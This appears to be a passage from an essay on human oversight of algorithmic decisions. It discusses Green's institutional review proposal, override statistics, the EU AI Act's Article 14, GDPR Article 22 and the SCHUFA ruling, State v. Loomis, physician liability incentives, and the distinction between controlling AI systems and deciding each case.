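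Green, like supporters of automation, doubts that people can catch a model's mistakes. But he proposes that institutions do most of the overseeing, rather than individual officials or the model deciding alone. This oversight would have two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

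A city might want to use a risk score to choose which families its child-protection staff should investigate. Under an ordinary oversight rule, it could buy the score and have a caseworker sign each decision. Under Green's proposal, it might first have to test caseworkers on old cases, some with wrong scores, and count how many of the errors they caught. If they caught few, the city couldn't use their signatures as a safeguard and would have to find a better one or give up the score.

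Green's proposal has drawbacks. Tests and public review take time, and meanwhile caseworkers would go on making unaided decisions, which may be worse and which nobody has had to justify in the same way. A test on old cases might also overstate how well caseworkers perform, since they would know they were being checked. And voters could approve a bad algorithm, particularly if it mostly affects people with little political influence. But Green seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency, because an agency that relies on human oversight to make an algorithm safe ought to know whether the oversight works.

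### Giving people authority where their overrides help

One compromise is to assign authority by type of case. An organisation would count correct and incorrect overrides of the model, as in the clinical studies described earlier, but separately for each type of case. People would keep the final decision where their correct overrides outnumbered the incorrect ones. In other types of case, they would need a second opinion or a stated reason to override the model.

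Some evidence suggests that letting people keep the final decision could work when they improve on the AI. A small group of bail judges improved on an algorithm, which gave them a claim to the final decision that most of their colleagues lacked. Radiologists and endoscopists who improved on weaker models had such a claim too.

Getting enough evidence is difficult. Suppose that 60% of a doctor's overrides are wrong. We would need about 100 overrides with known outcomes to be fairly confident that this wasn't bad luck. A doctor who overrides the model once a week would take two years to make that many, and by then the hospital would probably have a different model. Pooling doctors or similar cases would take less time, but an unusually good doctor in a poor group would then be denied authority. In some settings the outcomes are never known, as with defendants whom a judge keeps in jail.

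Margondai and colleagues propose a different middle course. They think the human role "must be redesigned rather than defended", with people putting more effort into specifying what a system should do, verifying its output and overseeing its use. Specification suits the value judgments described above. Verification is harder to recommend without testing, because people have usually been poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Margondai and colleagues also acknowledge that this shift has barely begun to appear in data on real jobs.

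### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main demands on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

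- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign people to oversee the system and to inform those who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

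Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

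Article 14 generally requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, but it does not require a person to decide every case. Someone who monitors the system and can step in may be enough. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

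This two-person rule protects people from wrongful identification, but it also makes missed matches more likely. If each checker confirms 10% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches but also only 81% of true ones. Under the tiebreaker arrangement described in the previous section, one person who agrees with the model is enough to confirm a match.

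Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for naming only automation bias. People may also reject good advice, and warnings about over-reliance could encourage this. A provider could try to comply by designing a system that makes users doubt its answers. The extra mistakes would then harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. This worry is realistic because people in the experiments described earlier already rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the article may reflect a decision to accept some human error for the sake of human autonomy. That choice is defensible, but it means that a system can satisfy Article 14 and still lead to less accurate decisions than the model would make alone.

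The duty to keep people "aware" of a bias will also be hard to enforce. A single mistaken approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was biased, because a careful person could have made the same mistake. Expert witnesses might look for a pattern in the records, such as a reviewer approving hundreds of cases within seconds of opening them. Some decisions, like those in the hiring example, have no agreed right answer to compare them with. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people and AI interact, so that providers have to keep up with the evidence.

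### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As the law firm TLT explains, an organisation may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can afterwards demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

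The leading ruling on what "solely" means is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, which had calculated her score, argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

The court disagreed. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the court noted a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score itself therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the process between two organisations. Bristows' *Who is making the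 (automated) decisions?* adds that the court held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

The ruling matters beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner observed on the day of the ruling that organisations often use AI systems in a similar way, to prepare decisions for people. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to change it, and even if the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's requirements for human oversight.

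When a model is much more accurate than the staff who use it, they will usually make the fewest mistakes by following it almost every time. But the more closely they follow it, the more likely a court is to treat its output as the decision. This gives organisations an incentive to look compliant by having staff override the model more often, whether or not the overrides are any good. It would be better to use one of the exceptions openly and offer a proper appeal.

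The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. But a negotiating draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this.

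### The Loomis ruling

American courts have approached the question through the right to a fair process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a COMPAS score that rated him a high risk. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't check how it calculated his score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether the person can safely stay in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method and concerns that it overstates the risk posed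 by minority offenders.

The court relied on judges to give the score the right amount of weight, which is the kind of assumption Green criticises. A judge who has seen a high score can sincerely list other reasons for a long sentence but not know whether they would have persuaded her as much if she hadn't seen the score. Still, *Loomis* also protects a sentence's role in expressing how much punishment a person deserves. Predictive accuracy can't measure that, and a group's average rate of reoffending is a poor reason to punish one of its members more.

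### How liability changes doctors' decisions

A doctor who has the last word may also have to pay for it, and this can change which advice she follows. Suppose she has to choose between two treatments, and thinks that the one the model recommends is right with probability $q$. Count the benefit of the right treatment as 1. Let $F$ be her expected penalty if she follows wrong advice, and $O$ her expected penalty if she overrides right advice. She will follow the model when

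$$q > \frac{1 + F}{2 + F + O}$$

If the two penalties are equal, she follows the model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, which is best for the patient. If $F$ is 1 and $O$ is 0, she follows it only when she is more than two-thirds sure that it is right. If $F$ is 0 and $O$ is 1, she follows it whenever she is more than one-third sure. So the same doctor could rely on the same model too little in one legal system and too much in another.

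*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyses an American version of this problem. A 2024 federal rule forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. The government has said that providers aren't liable for algorithms they didn't develop, but may be liable for decisions they make relying on them. In the paper's mathematical model, a physician incurs a penalty if she follows wrong advice about a patient from a disadvantaged group for which the AI is less accurate.

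In a simplified example, a physician is 70% sure of a treatment for a patient in the disadvantaged group, and the AI is right 80% of the time for that group. Consulting it would help the patient. But if the physician faces a penalty of 0.6 for following the AI when it is wrong, following it is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.68 to her, less than the 0.70 she gets by deciding alone, so she doesn't consult it. She would use the AI for a patient in the other group, because no such penalty applies. The rule is meant to protect disadvantaged patients, but here it deprives one of them of better advice.

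A larger penalty can reverse this, because the company has a reason to improve its product when physicians stop using it. If the penalty rises to 0.9 and the company responds by raising accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 85%, following the AI is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.715, and the physician uses it again. In the full model, as liability increases, the use of AI for disadvantaged patients first falls and then rises.

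Luan and colleagues also find that a law requiring equal accuracy for both groups can harm both, because the company may comply mainly by making the AI less accurate for the advantaged group. Physicians who earn money each time they use the AI may also use it when they shouldn't.

These results are theoretical, and Luan and colleagues deliberately leave out malpractice, the more familiar risk for doctors. The federal rule was still in force in October 2026, but an executive order directs agencies to give such cases lower priority, so the real penalty may be small. Even so, the analysis shows a drawback of the argument from accountability. A doctor who must answer for each decision has a reason to choose what is safest for her, which isn't always the most accurate choice for the patient.

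### Control over systems and the last word on each case

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon start improving itself without human direction, in remarks the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

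Controlling an AI system is different from deciding each case, so the need for human control doesn't by itself justify giving doctors and judges the final decision. People control a diagnostic model if they choose where to use it, set its goals, monitor its results, and can change it or switch it off. They could do all this while the model reads thousands of scans without a doctor's approval. If nobody at a hospital can tell that the model is getting worse, people there don't have much control over it, even if a doctor approves every diagnosis.

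Someone can therefore agree with Burnham and still want a model to decide routine cases by itself. But the two questions affect each other. To know when to switch off a diagnostic model, a hospital needs people who can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and it may have fewer of them after the model has made all the diagnoses for years. It could help some doctors keep this skill by having them diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, which would also show whether the model was still more accurate than they were.
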